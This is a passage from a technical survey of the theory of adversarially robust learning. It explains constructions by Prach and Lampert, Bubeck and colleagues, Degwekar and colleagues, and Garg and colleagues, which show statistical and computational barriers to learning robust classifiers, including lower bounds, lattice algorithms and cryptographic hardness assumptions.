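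A more powerful kind of question does help. The learner proposes a classifier and a training example, and the labeller either confirms that the classifier is correct on every version of the example within a certain number of flips or returns a version that the classifier gets wrong. For conjunctions, the learner starts with a rule so strict that nothing satisfies it. Each counterexample lets the learner remove at least one unnecessary requirement, and there are at most 2d to remove. On the order of (d + log(1/δ))/α examples and about as many questions are enough for any distribution.

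The labeller must check inputs as many bit flips away from the training data as the adversary can reach. Suppose every training input consists of zeros, and the true rule requires either the first b bits or the first b + 1 bits to be 1. Every input within b − 1 flips of the training data is negative under both rules, so a labeller who checks only those inputs can't help the learner determine which rule is true. An adversary who switches on the first b bits produces an input on which the rules disagree.

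In practice, using such a labeller would resemble adversarial training in which someone checks what the correct label is for each attacked input. Ordinary adversarial training keeps the original label without checking it.

### A tiny feature that gives the label away

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert constructed a family of problems in which learning an accurate classifier requires no data, but learning a robust one requires exponentially many examples. This result doesn't depend on the true-label definition of robustness.

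The first d − 1 coordinates of an input are random signs, each +1 or −1. A table assigns a label of +1 or −1 to each of the 2^(d−1) possible sign patterns, and a coin toss decides each entry. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a small number, such as 0.01.

The sign of the last coordinate always equals the label, so a fixed linear classifier is perfectly accurate. A robust classifier also exists. It rounds each of the first d − 1 coordinates to the nearest sign and looks up the pattern in the table, so no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than 1 can change its answer.

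An adversary with radius 0.01 can set the last coordinate to zero, after which only the table determines the label. The learner knows the table's entries only for patterns in the training data and must guess the rest. Since n examples reveal at most n entries, the robust error averaged over all tables is at least 1/2 − n/2^d. In 23 dimensions, a learner with 50,000 examples has an expected robust error of at least 49.4%. Reaching 1% takes about 16 million examples, and this number doubles with every added dimension.

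Prach and Lampert also proved that robust learning never needs many more than exponentially many examples when the inputs are bounded. Suppose each of the d coordinates lies between 0 and 1, and some classifier is robust at ℓ∞ radius r. Inputs of different classes are then at least 2r apart. The proof divides the space into boxes of side r and classifies each new input by its nearest training example. If a new input's box contains a training example, the answer is correct for every perturbation smaller than r/2. With 37·⌈1/r⌉^d examples, where ⌈1/r⌉ means 1/r rounded up, 99% of inputs fall into such a box on average.

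With r = 16/255 and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, this bound is about 10³⁷⁰⁰ examples. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels allows. Prach and Lampert estimated an effective dimension of about 28 from how quickly the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the dataset grows. Even so, they calculated that bringing the nearest image to within an ℓ2 distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images.

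### Does CIFAR-10 resemble the construction?

The experiments used networks whose output can't change by more than the input does. This property gives a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy, called certified robust accuracy. The perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of at most 36/255.

In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10 with total computation held fixed, doubling the number of images raised certified robust accuracy by about five points. More computation on the same images helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. Together, the curves for CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and MNIST formed an S shape, starting near chance and flattening near 100%.

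To look for weak but informative features, they split the images into principal components, which are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the data vary along them. They then trained ordinary and robust networks on different groups of components.

| Components used | Share of total variance | Standard accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
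| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 account for only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network can use them to classify 85% of new images correctly. A small perturbation can erase them, so a robust classifier can't rely on them. They play the same role as the last coordinate in the construction.

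Combining these with the first 16 components gives the closest match. A robust network can fit the strong features, reaching 65% certified robust accuracy on the training images but only 35% on new ones. Unlike the construction, the full dataset also contains components 17 to 512. The first 512 components support almost the same robust accuracy as all 3,072, so CIFAR-10 has strong features that generalize.

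The restricted design of the robust networks does not explain the gap. The same network reached 93.2% standard accuracy when trained with one loss function and 61.7% certified robust accuracy when trained with another, but it did not reach both at once.

### Why the upper bounds still hold

Monotone conjunctions have VC dimension d, so the distribution-free theorems guarantee robust learning from about d/α examples. These theorems use the original-label definition, under which the problem with 20 required bits is trivial. A classifier that always answers "no" is wrong only when the original input satisfies the rule, so its robust error is one in a million. The learner needs exponentially many examples only when it must also correctly label altered inputs of a kind that almost never occurs in the training data.

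Prach and Lampert use the original-label definition, but, as in the example of the camera's mark, a robust classifier has to come from a much richer class than the accurate one. A class that contains a robust classifier for every possible table can label all 2^(d−1) sign patterns in every way, so its VC dimension is at least 2^(d−1). The bound v/α is therefore exponential in d, and so is the bound of Bubeck and colleagues for RERM, since there are 2^(2^(d−1)) candidate tables.

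Changing the definition of robust error can also remove the need for exponentially many examples. If the true label of every input, altered or not, is the sign of its last coordinate, the simple linear classifier in this construction has zero true-label robust error.

The conjunction results seem the less relevant of the two for photographs, because perturbations of 8/255 rarely change what a picture shows, as the human study of attacked CIFAR-10 images indicated. True-label robustness makes more sense for checklists and similar rules, where changing a few entries can change the correct answer. But the entries in real checklists aren't independent random bits, and a dataset collected for training would usually include more than one positive case in a million.

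Like photographs, the inputs in Prach and Lampert's construction contain faint features that predict the label and that an adversary can erase. The random table is much less realistic. Changing one sign gives an unrelated label, so a learner can't use a training example to predict the labels of similar inputs, and robust accuracy stays near chance until the data cover a sizeable share of all patterns. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, robust accuracy rises steadily with each doubling of the data, and networks are robust on many photographs unlike any they were trained on.

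## A hidden subspace: a robust classifier that statistical algorithms cannot find

Prach and Lampert hid a random table behind a faint feature that reveals the label. Robust learning fails there for lack of data, because no algorithm can work out random entries it hasn't seen. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues had already used a similar feature to hide a pattern that a modest number of examples determines, but that a broad class of algorithms can't find in any reasonable time. This supports the third of the four explanations, that the data suffice but the computation is intractable.

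### Why a modest number of examples is enough

Bubeck and colleagues' bound for RERM with finitely many candidates has a short derivation. Suppose every task in a known family has a robust classifier, and the learner lists one for each task, N in total. A candidate with robust error above α makes no robust errors on n examples with probability at most (1−α)^n, which is below e^(−αn). The probability that at least one such candidate makes no robust errors is therefore at most N·e^(−αn), which falls below δ once n reaches ln(N/δ)/α. With 2^1000 candidates and α = δ = 1%, about 70,000 examples are enough.

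If the best candidate has robust error R instead of zero, finding a classifier with robust error within α of R takes on the order of (R + α)·log(N)/α² examples. With α = 1%, R = 10% requires eleven times as many examples as R = 0. The later theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri gives a tighter bound, because v is at most log₂ N and can be far smaller, but the simple bound is enough for the hard task.

Real families of tasks are usually infinite, so Bubeck and colleagues grouped similar tasks and kept one candidate classifier per group. One candidate can serve many tasks because small differences between tasks have a limited effect on robustness. Changing a small share of the data arbitrarily adds at most that share to a classifier's robust error, and moving every input by a small distance reduces the radius at which the classifier is robust by at most that distance.

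They applied this to data that resemble the output of a neural network generator. The number of examples needed is then at most proportional to the number of weights times the number of layers, up to a logarithmic factor. They took this as evidence that a shortage of data is not the explanation. The bound shows that the number of examples need not be exponential, provided a robust classifier exists, but it doesn't show that existing datasets are large enough. For a generator with 10 million weights, the bound exceeds 10 million examples, which is 200 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

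### Two distributions with the same moments

The hard task starts from two distributions on the number line that are easy to tell apart from individual points but hard to distinguish by averaging. One takes the values +1 and −1 with probability 1/2 each. The other takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. The table compares their moments (the averages of the powers of x) with those of a standard Gaussian.

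| Average of | Standard Gaussian | ±1 | 0 and ±√3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x⁴ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| x⁵ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x⁶ | 15 | 1 | 9 |

All three have the same first three moments, but the two discrete distributions share no points. Their closest points, 1 and √3, are 0.73 apart.

This construction extends to any number of moments. The values ±1 are the roots of x² − 1, and 0 and ±√3 are the roots of x³ − 3x. Both are Hermite polynomials, a standard sequence with one polynomial of each degree. With suitable weights, the m roots of the polynomial of degree m match the first 2m − 1 moments of a Gaussian. For example, the ten roots of the degree-10 polynomial and the eleven roots of the degree-11 polynomial both match the first 19 moments, and the closest points of the two sets are still 0.33 apart. As m grows, this distance shrinks only in proportion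 to 1/√m.

Bubeck and colleagues then blur the points slightly by shrinking each value by a tiny factor and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/m, which preserves the matched moments. Since 1/m is much smaller than 1/√m when m is large, the two distributions still barely overlap.

### Hiding the difference

We now choose a random direction in d-dimensional space. Inputs from one class follow the first distribution along this direction, inputs from the other class follow the second, and both have standard Gaussian noise in every other direction. Each class then looks like a stack of thin parallel layers, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. Anyone who knows the direction can tell an input's class from its position along it.

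The layers are nearly undetectable without knowing the hidden direction. For the ±1 class in 10,000 dimensions, without the added noise, the average fourth power along a guessed direction is 3 − 2c⁴, where c is the cosine of the angle between the guess and the hidden direction. This average is 1 for the right guess, compared with 3 for pure Gaussian noise. A random guess typically has a cosine of about 0.01, so the average differs from 3 by only 0.00000002. Detecting this difference would take more than 10¹⁷ examples.

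A learner can do better by comparing all directions at once. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, estimate that doing this with moments takes roughly d^(m+1) examples if m moments match. That is polynomial in d for any fixed m, so the smallest case isn't hard in the formal sense, but with 19 matched moments in 10,000 dimensions it is 10⁸⁰ examples. In the hard task, the number of matched moments grows with d.

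With a single hidden direction, the classes are only about 1/√m apart, so even the ideal classifier withstands only tiny perturbations. Bubeck and colleagues therefore use k orthogonal hidden directions, which span a hidden subspace, and draw the coordinate along each one independently. Their ideal classifier measures an input along all k directions and picks the class whose layers contain at least 90% of the measurements. To turn an input that fits one class into one that fits the other, an adversary must change at least 80% of the hidden coordinates by about 1/√m each, a total ℓ2 distance of order √(k/m). In the smallest case without noise, 100 hidden directions put the classes at least 7.3 apart.

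The last step adds a coordinate like the one in Prach and Lampert's construction. It equals 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, so logistic regression quickly learns a perfectly accurate classifier, but an adversary with radius ρ can erase the difference. A fast robust learner would therefore also quickly tell the two stacks of layers apart.

The examples nevertheless determine a robust classifier. Bubeck and colleagues draw the hidden subspace from a finite list of subspaces that are almost at right angles to each other. The list is exponentially long, but the logarithm of its length is at most of order d, so by the finite-family bound, RERM over the list finds a classifier with robust error below 1% using on the order of d examples. However, RERM would have to try exponentially many subspaces.

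### Why statistical queries don't find the subspace

To show that no faster method exists within a broad class, they used the statistical query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced for learning theory. An SQ algorithm learns about the data through queries rather than individual examples. In each query, it submits a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data distribution, with an error of up to τ chosen by an adversary. An algorithm that makes T queries can be run on about T/τ² real examples, so a single query with τ = 0.01 requires about 10,000 examples.

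The lower bound depends on the pairwise correlation between two versions of the same class with different hidden subspaces. If the versions have densities P₁ and P₂, this correlation is the integral of P₁P₂/G minus 1, where G is the density of pure Gaussian noise. When each version has one hidden direction, the correlation is a power series in the cosine between the two directions, and each moment that matches the Gaussian's removes a term. If the cosine is 0.01 and the first 19 moments match, the first remaining term contains 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, so the two versions deviate from Gaussian noise in almost unrelated ways.

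The rest is a counting argument:

1. Because the deviations are almost unrelated, any single query can detect only a tiny fraction of the possible subspaces.
2. For all other subspaces, the average for either class is within τ of the average for pure noise, so the adversary can return the latter.
3. Until a query happens to detect the true subspace, the learner has received the same answers for both classes and knows nothing about how they differ.
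4. There are exponentially many subspaces, so the learner needs exponentially many queries.

This holds even if the oracle's answers are exponentially precise, which no polynomial number of examples could achieve. It also holds for classifiers only slightly better than guessing. And it holds for any adversary with a radius above ρ, however small ρ is, so the learner can't make the problem easier by settling for less robustness than the ideal classifier has.

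The proof limits how robust that ideal classifier can be, because extra hidden directions also make the classes easier to distinguish from noise. It requires k·log m to be small compared with m·log d, so √(k/m) must stay below the order of √(log d/log m). This bound is a constant if m is a small fixed power of d. The 2019 version of the paper reaches a radius of (log d)^0.49 by letting m grow more slowly and accepting less precise queries. In a million dimensions, that radius is 3.6, ignoring constant factors, while a typical input has length 1,000.

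### Which learning methods the model covers

Bubeck and colleagues noted that logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent all fit the SQ model. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) adds local search and methods based on eigenvalues or moments to the list. Adversarial training also fits the model, because each step averages gradients over a batch of attacked examples, which amounts to a batch of statistical queries.

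The lower bound applies to stochastic gradient descent only when the gradients have limited numerical precision. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proved that the method is no more powerful than SQ learning if the gradients are coarse enough relative to the batch size. With sufficiently precise gradients, it can simulate any algorithm that looks at individual examples.

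Nearest-neighbour classification is outside the model because it compares a new input with individual training examples. Bubeck and colleagues expected it to fail anyway, because the classes agree in so many moments that distances from a new input to examples of either class have almost the same distribution. They concluded that it probably needs exponentially many examples, but they didn't prove this.

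They also believed that the task is hard for every efficient algorithm. At the time, the only problems known to have both an exponential SQ lower bound and a fast algorithm involved linear equations over finite fields, which Gaussian elimination solves. A fast algorithm for their real-valued task would therefore be "a remarkable breakthrough in SQ theory".

### The lattice algorithms that beat the bound without noise

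In December 2021, two teams found fast algorithms for close relatives of the task. In *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) considered inputs whose coordinate along one hidden direction is exactly +1 or −1. Their algorithm needs only d + 1 examples, while the best earlier fast algorithm needed about d².

An example in two dimensions shows how it works. Let the hidden direction be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the learner sees the inputs (0.2, 1.1), (−1.56, −0.08) and (1.16, 0.38). Three vectors in two dimensions always satisfy a linear relation. Here, 5 times the first, minus 12 times the second, minus 17 times the third is zero. The same relation must hold for the inputs' coordinates along any direction, including the hidden one, where each coordinate is +1 or −1. The learner therefore looks for signs with

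5x₁ − 12x₂ − 17x₃ = 0.

The only solutions are (+1, −1, +1) and its opposite. Given these signs, ordinary linear equations recover the hidden direction, up to a reversal.

In d dimensions there are 2^(d+1) sign patterns, too many to try. The learner instead uses the Lenstra-Lenstra-Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which quickly finds unusually short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Zadik and colleagues set up a lattice in which the correct signs correspond to such a vector.

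The method relies on an exact relation, so it fails when there is noise in the hidden direction. With 101 examples in 100 dimensions, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ sign patterns. Suppose the coefficients are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and the hidden coordinates have noise of standard deviation 0.01. The correct signs then give a sum of about 0.01 instead of zero, and around 10²⁸ wrong patterns come at least as close to zero.

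Diakonikolas and Kane independently found a similar algorithm that tolerates a little noise. It uses 2d examples, which satisfy d linear relations instead of one. It can also handle layers at irregular positions, so the uneven spacing of the Hermite roots would not by itself keep the task hard. But the noise must still be exponentially small in d. In 1,000 dimensions, that is something like 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰¹, while the noise in the task of Bubeck and colleagues is 1/m, which is above 0.001 because m is less than d. Their task therefore has far too much noise for either algorithm. Zadik and colleagues write that, for the same reason, their result doesn't bypass the SQ lower bound for the original one-direction version of the construction, whose layers have non-negligible thickness.

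The two algorithms nevertheless weaken SQ hardness as evidence. In 2021, the known SQ lower bounds didn't cover layers of zero thickness, so it was unclear whether the algorithms had beaten any SQ bound. Diakonikolas and colleagues settled this in 2024 by proving that matching moments are enough for SQ hardness, with or without noise, and for hidden subspaces as well as single directions. The noise-free problem with many matched moments is therefore exponentially hard for SQ algorithms, but it can be solved in polynomial time using on the order of d examples. Bubeck and colleagues had considered this kind of breakthrough unlikely, though it doesn't extend to their noisy task.

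Lower bounds for other restricted algorithms have the same weakness. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) studies the hidden-direction problem for a powerful family of optimization methods, but lattice reduction also beats those methods when there is no noise. Zadik and colleagues argue that such bounds are still meaningful for problems with enough noise. The conjecture they cite assumes noise of a fixed size, however small, whereas the layers in the hard task get thinner as d grows. For noise that shrinks with d, cryptography gives better evidence.

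### What continuous learning with errors adds

Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of solving linear equations with small random errors in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Many encryption schemes depend on its difficulty. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination solves it easily. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version with real numbers. Each example consists of a Gaussian vector y and a number z. To produce z, one measures y along a secret direction, divides by a spacing s, keeps the fractional part and adds a little noise.

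The examples with z close to 0 form equally spaced layers, almost the same as one class of the hard task. Examples with z close to 1/2 form a second set of layers halfway between the first. If no efficient algorithm can tell the values of z from random numbers, none can tell the two sets of layers apart.

Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for continuous LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating certain lattice problems, even in their hardest cases. Cryptographers have long assumed that no such quantum algorithm exists. The theorem applies when the spacing is at most 1/(2√d) and the thickness of the layers shrinks no faster than a power of d. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) later connected the problem directly to ordinary LWE and established hardness without the quantum step.

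Unlike an SQ lower bound, this result covers every efficient algorithm, including lattice reduction and nearest neighbour, but it depends on an unproven assumption, while the SQ bound is unconditional. Both results are consistent with the algorithms that solve the noise-free case. Bruna and colleagues used LLL to solve continuous LWE without noise, just as Gaussian elimination solves ordinary LWE without errors.

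The theorem doesn't cover the distributions of Bubeck and colleagues, whose layers are at the roots of Hermite polynomials and so aren't equally spaced. Bruna and colleagues still regard it as answering the open question Bubeck and colleagues raised, whether the difficulty extends beyond the SQ model. The exact positions of the layers hardly matter for the argument, because adding the label-revealing coordinate to equally spaced layers also gives a task that is easy to learn accurately but hard to learn robustly.

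The perturbations in this version are also small. With one hidden direction, the layers are only about 1/√d apart, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. Moving them much further apart would make the problem easier, because a simple method based on second moments solves it in time of order exp(1/s²) when the layers are s apart. Bruna and colleagues showed that the problem remains hard with k hidden directions, which increases the distance by a factor of √k, up to about 1 when k is close to d. Other constructions, based on cryptographic assumptions, allow much larger perturbations.

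### Are natural distributions like this?

Bubeck and colleagues called this the most important open question. They had no hardness result for natural distributions, and they noted that researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images would look like.

The construction takes a problem that is already hard to learn and adds a coordinate that reveals the label. Robust learning is hard only because the adversary can erase that coordinate. The same construction works with any hard learning problem, so it shows that a computational barrier can exist but not how common such barriers are. Prach and Lampert found on CIFAR-10 that photographs contain erasable features of this kind. For the same barrier to arise in photographs, what remains after erasing those features would also have to be hard to learn.

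A computational barrier of this kind could account for at most part of the robust error that remains on CIFAR-10. In the hard task, no efficient SQ algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing under attack. On CIFAR-10, guessing among the ten classes gives 10% accuracy, while adversarial training, which is essentially an SQ method, has reached about 75% under attack. For the barrier to account for even part of the remaining error, some robust features of photographs would have to look like noise to gradient-based training, and neither the SQ bound nor the hardness of continuous LWE gives any reason to think that they do.

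## Pseudorandom generators and codes: robust classifiers hidden by cryptography

The hidden-subspace task's ideal classifier withstands only small perturbations, and the SQ bound doesn't cover every algorithm. In November 2018, Bubeck and colleagues removed both limitations by using cryptography to build a new task. The new task has a robust classifier that withstands perturbations comparable in size to the inputs, but if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than chance under attack.

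### Robustness by counting

They started from the pseudorandom generator behind the amended first explanation, which stretches a seed of d/2 bits into d bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. With d = 1,000, the generator has at most 2^500 outputs. Each output has at most 2^469 strings within 100 bit flips of it, so at most 2^969 of the 2^1000 possible strings are that close to any output, and a random string has less than a one in two billion chance of being one of them. The rule "generated if within 50 flips of an output, random otherwise" therefore almost always stays correct when an adversary flips any 50 bits.

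However, no efficient algorithm can apply this rule. To get a robust classifier that is fast but impossible to learn, Bubeck and colleagues needed a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes an otherwise infeasible calculation easy.

### The factors of N as a trapdoor

They chose the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which dates from 1986. It works with remainders after division by N, the product of two large primes p and q that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Apart from multiples of p or q, every square has four square roots in this arithmetic, and exactly one of them is itself a square. Finding that root is easy for anyone who knows p and q, and cryptographers believe it is infeasible for everyone else.

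For example, let N = 7 × 11 = 77. Modulo 77, the square roots of 25 are 5, 16, 61 and 72, and only 16 is itself a square. Repeating the step takes 16 to 4 and 4 to 9, since 9² = 81 leaves a remainder of 4. The generator starts from a seed and repeatedly takes the root that is itself a square, outputting 1 if that root is odd and 0 if it is even. The seed 25 gives 0, 0, 1 and so on.

In the classification task, one class consists of seeds followed by the bits the generator makes from them, and the other consists of random strings. Someone who knows p and q can classify a string by recomputing the bits from the seed and checking whether they match. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell squares from certain non-squares modulo pq without knowing the factors. If this assumption holds, the bits look random even to someone who sees the seed but doesn't know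 the factors. Adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes the task easy to learn accurately, but an adversary who erases this coordinate reduces every efficient learner to near chance.

The barrier is purely computational. If N has 2,000 bits, there are at most 2^2000 possible tasks. By the bound for RERM over a finite family, about 139,000 examples are enough to reach 1% robust error with 99% confidence.

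### A flaw in the seed, and its repair

Bubeck and colleagues claimed that each of these tasks has a classifier that is both efficient and robust to very large perturbations, but their two arguments are about different classifiers. The counting argument gives a robust rule that takes exponential time, while knowing the factors of N gives a fast test for unaltered strings.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) pointed out in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* that the fast test tolerates only a constant number of flipped bits. Flips in the generated bits matter little, because the test can accept a string if most of its bits match. But if even one bit of the seed is flipped, only about half of the recomputed bits match. The test can try to undo the flips by searching nearby seeds, but the number of seeds to search grows quickly with the number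 of flips. For a seed of 2,000 bits, there are about 2 million ways to flip two bits and about 3 × 10²⁶ ways to flip ten.

Nobody knows whether the factors allow a faster method. Degwekar and colleagues noted that a simpler question, whether the factors help when the seed is missing, is a long-standing open problem in computational number theory.

The criticism is correct. In the 2019 conference version of their paper, Bubeck and colleagues added a remark that an adversary can corrupt the seed, so it is unclear whether an efficient robust classifier exists. They also adopted the fix that Degwekar and colleagues had proposed, encoding each string with an error-correcting code.

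Such a code adds redundancy so that a decoder can undo errors. The simplest one repeats every bit three times, and the decoder takes a majority vote, which corrects any single flip. Better codes lengthen the string by only a constant factor and can efficiently correct flips in an eighth of all bits, wherever they occur. The classifier corrects the flips, then uses the factors to test the restored string.

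### A pseudorandom table inside a code

Degwekar and colleagues also built a simpler task that needs a weaker assumption. It uses a pseudorandom function, which gives each input a one-bit answer that depends on a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the answers quickly, but the answers look like coin tosses to everyone else, even people who have already seen many of them. Cryptographers can build these functions from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The existence of one-way functions is the minimal assumption of cryptography.

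Each input contains a random string x and the function's output on x in class 0, or the opposite output in class 1. An error-correcting code encodes both parts, and an extra bit gives the label. An adversary can overwrite the extra bit, and classifying the input then requires predicting the function's output on a new x, which no efficient learner can do noticeably better than chance. Someone with the key can correct flips in up to an eighth of the encoded bits, compute the function's output on x and compare it with the decoded one.

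This is close to Prach and Lampert's random table, except that the entries are pseudorandom and determined by a short key, which makes the barrier computational instead of information-theoretic. With a 128-bit key, about 9,300 examples are enough for a robust error of 1% with 99% confidence, but the learner might have to try all 2^128 keys.

A similar task has no efficient robust classifier. It replaces the pseudorandom function with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute noticeably better than by guessing, even if the algorithm is designed for that specific function. Such functions provably exist, so this result needs no cryptographic assumption. A classifier with unlimited time can still correct the flips and compute the function.

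The drawback is that generating the data also requires computing the hard function. Degwekar and colleagues avoided this with a one-way permutation, a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output. The data source draws a random string z, applies the permutation to z, and computes one bit of information about z, all of which is easy. The classifier receives only the permutation's output and would have to invert the permutation to predict the bit.

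### When the perturbation itself creates the difficulty

In the tasks with a label-revealing bit, the adversary only has to erase that bit, because the rest of the input is already hard to learn from. Degwekar and colleagues also constructed a task without such a bit, where learning is easy until the adversary adds noise.

Its inputs are bit strings. Those in class 0 satisfy a list of parity checks, each requiring a certain group of bits to contain an even number of ones. Inputs in class 1 are strings from class 0 with every bit flipped. Given enough examples, Gaussian elimination identifies every string in each class. The learner can then classify unaltered inputs perfectly and generate new ones.

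The robust classifier depends on a hidden set of checks that each involve only a few bits. Suppose the inputs have 28,800 bits and there are 3,600 checks on 19 bits each, with no bit in more than 19 checks. Before an attack, an input from class 0 passes every check, and an input from class 1 fails every check because flipping all 19 bits turns an even number of ones into an odd number. An adversary who flips 60 bits changes the result of at most 60 × 19 = 1,140 checks. The class 0 input then still passes at least 2,460 checks and the class 1 input passes at most 1,140, so counting the passed checks gives the right class.

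The learner can't find these short checks. The ones it gets from Gaussian elimination typically involve about half of all bits, and a few random flips make the result of such a check no better than a coin toss. The learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, a relative of LWE for bits, implies that no efficient learner does noticeably better than chance on the altered inputs. (The assumption concerns how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and the sizes above only illustrate the classifier.)

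On CIFAR-10, better generated images made networks more robust. In this task, the learner has a perfect generator and can make unlimited labelled examples, yet its accuracy under attack is still no better than chance.

The type of barrier also depends on the perturbation radius. In a nearly identical task, the adversary can flip a constant fraction of the bits, such as a tenth, which is too many for the short checks to work. A stronger version of the LPN assumption then implies that no efficient robust classifier exists, although an exponential-time robust classifier does.

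| Task | Flips that an efficient robust classifier withstands | Assumption behind the hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Generator outputs or random strings | No such classifier exists | Pseudorandom generators exist |
| Blum-Blum-Shub strings | A constant number, as far as anyone knows | Quadratic residuosity |
| Blum-Blum-Shub strings in a code | A constant fraction of the bits | Quadratic residuosity |
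| Pseudorandom function in a code | An eighth of the bits | One-way functions exist |
| Hard function in a code | No such classifier exists | None |
| Parity checks, few flips | About the square root of the input length | LPN |
| Parity checks, many flips | No such classifier exists | LPN, even after unlimited preprocessing |

### Hard tasks would yield new cryptography

These tasks all use cryptography or functions chosen for their difficulty. Conversely, Degwekar and colleagues proved that if a task has a robust classifier but learning one is hard enough, the task can be used to build cryptography.

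Suppose a robust classifier exists, but a single efficient attack keeps every efficiently learned classifier near chance. The robust classifier can still tell the two classes apart after the attack, so the attacked distributions must be very different, yet no efficient algorithm can distinguish them. If an efficient procedure can generate such a pair of distributions, they yield a one-way function by a standard theorem, which is enough for encryption with a shared secret key.

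Some tasks would even give a form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret can read it. To send a bit, the sender draws an input from class 0 or class 1, attacks it and transmits the result. The receiver can read the bit with the robust classifier, but an eavesdropper can't. This works only if the sender can generate new inputs and the receiver already has the robust classifier. For a task that comes from nature, there may be no one who can supply that classifier.

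Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result, since either a robust classifier can be learned efficiently or cryptographers gain a new tool. They would find it very surprising if classifying images gave rise to public-key encryption. They therefore suggest, as an optimistic interpretation, that for natural tasks a robust classifier can be found efficiently whenever one exists, but the right algorithm has not yet been discovered. Bubeck and colleagues list this as their fourth explanation.

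However, the theorem needs strong conditions. The same attack has to work against every learned classifier, whereas attacks on real networks usually follow the gradients of the network they target. Degwekar and colleagues don't know whether hardness against such tailored attacks also implies one-way functions. The theorem also requires that, on a two-class task, learned classifiers are right on at most 60% of attacked inputs while the robust classifier is right on at least 90%. Networks on CIFAR-10 are far above chance under attack, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The converse makes it unlikely that a robust classifier for photographs exists but is completely hidden from learners. A smaller computational barrier, one that lowers robust accuracy by ten or twenty points, wouldn't necessarily yield any cryptography.

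A hard task also doesn't have to look artificial. Degwekar and colleagues consider the parity-check task relatively natural because the problem of decoding noisy strings arose independently of robust classification.

### Adversarial examples that nobody can find

Computational hardness can also hinder the attacker. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, built classifiers whose adversarial examples exist but are infeasible to find.

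Garg and colleagues use digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a short signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, signing a new message is infeasible. The method starts from any classification task and any classifier that has adversarial examples. It extends each input x with a signature of x and the matching public key, and protects the public key with an error-correcting code. Every input gets its own pair of keys, so anyone can generate data for the task.

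The new classifier decodes the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it gives x to the old classifier. Otherwise it reports tampering. An attacker has two ways to get a changed x past this check:

- **Keep the public key.** The attacker must then forge a signature for the changed x, which is infeasible.
- **Substitute another key.** The attacker can then sign anything, but the code ensures that replacing the key takes more bit flips than the attacker is allowed.

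An efficient attacker's success rate is therefore at most slightly higher than the old classifier's standard error. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find an adversarial example for the old classifier and then forge the example's signature by exhaustive search. The signature is short, so forging it adds few flips, and the attacker succeeds at least as often as against the old classifier.

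Garg and colleagues also applied this construction to tasks like those of Degwekar and colleagues. In the resulting task, an attacker with unlimited computation can defeat any classifier an efficient learner produces, but some classifier is robust against all efficient attackers.

The guarantee counts an attack as failed if the classifier reports tampering. Changing one bit of x triggers a report, so an attacker can easily stop the classifier from answering. That would be a serious problem for a car reading a traffic sign. Garg and colleagues therefore built a second task in which the classifier must always give a label. Efficient attackers almost never succeed on this task, while attackers with unlimited computation succeed about half the time. Unlike the first method, this construction can't be added to an arbitrary task.

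The first construction relies on signatures that the data source attaches to the inputs, which ordinary photographs don't have. For some kinds of data, computational hardness can't stop the attacker. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) studies inputs whose coordinates are independent. According to Garg and colleagues, it shows that an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples for such inputs by changing only a small fraction of the coordinates.

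Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones on data that is easy to generate, then it is possible to generate logical puzzles that have solutions no efficient algorithm can find. Whether image classifiers can gain robustness this way remains open.

### Replacing cryptography with NP-hardness

Cryptographic assumptions are stronger than the assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, showed that the weaker assumption is enough to prove a trade-off between computation and data in ordinary learning.

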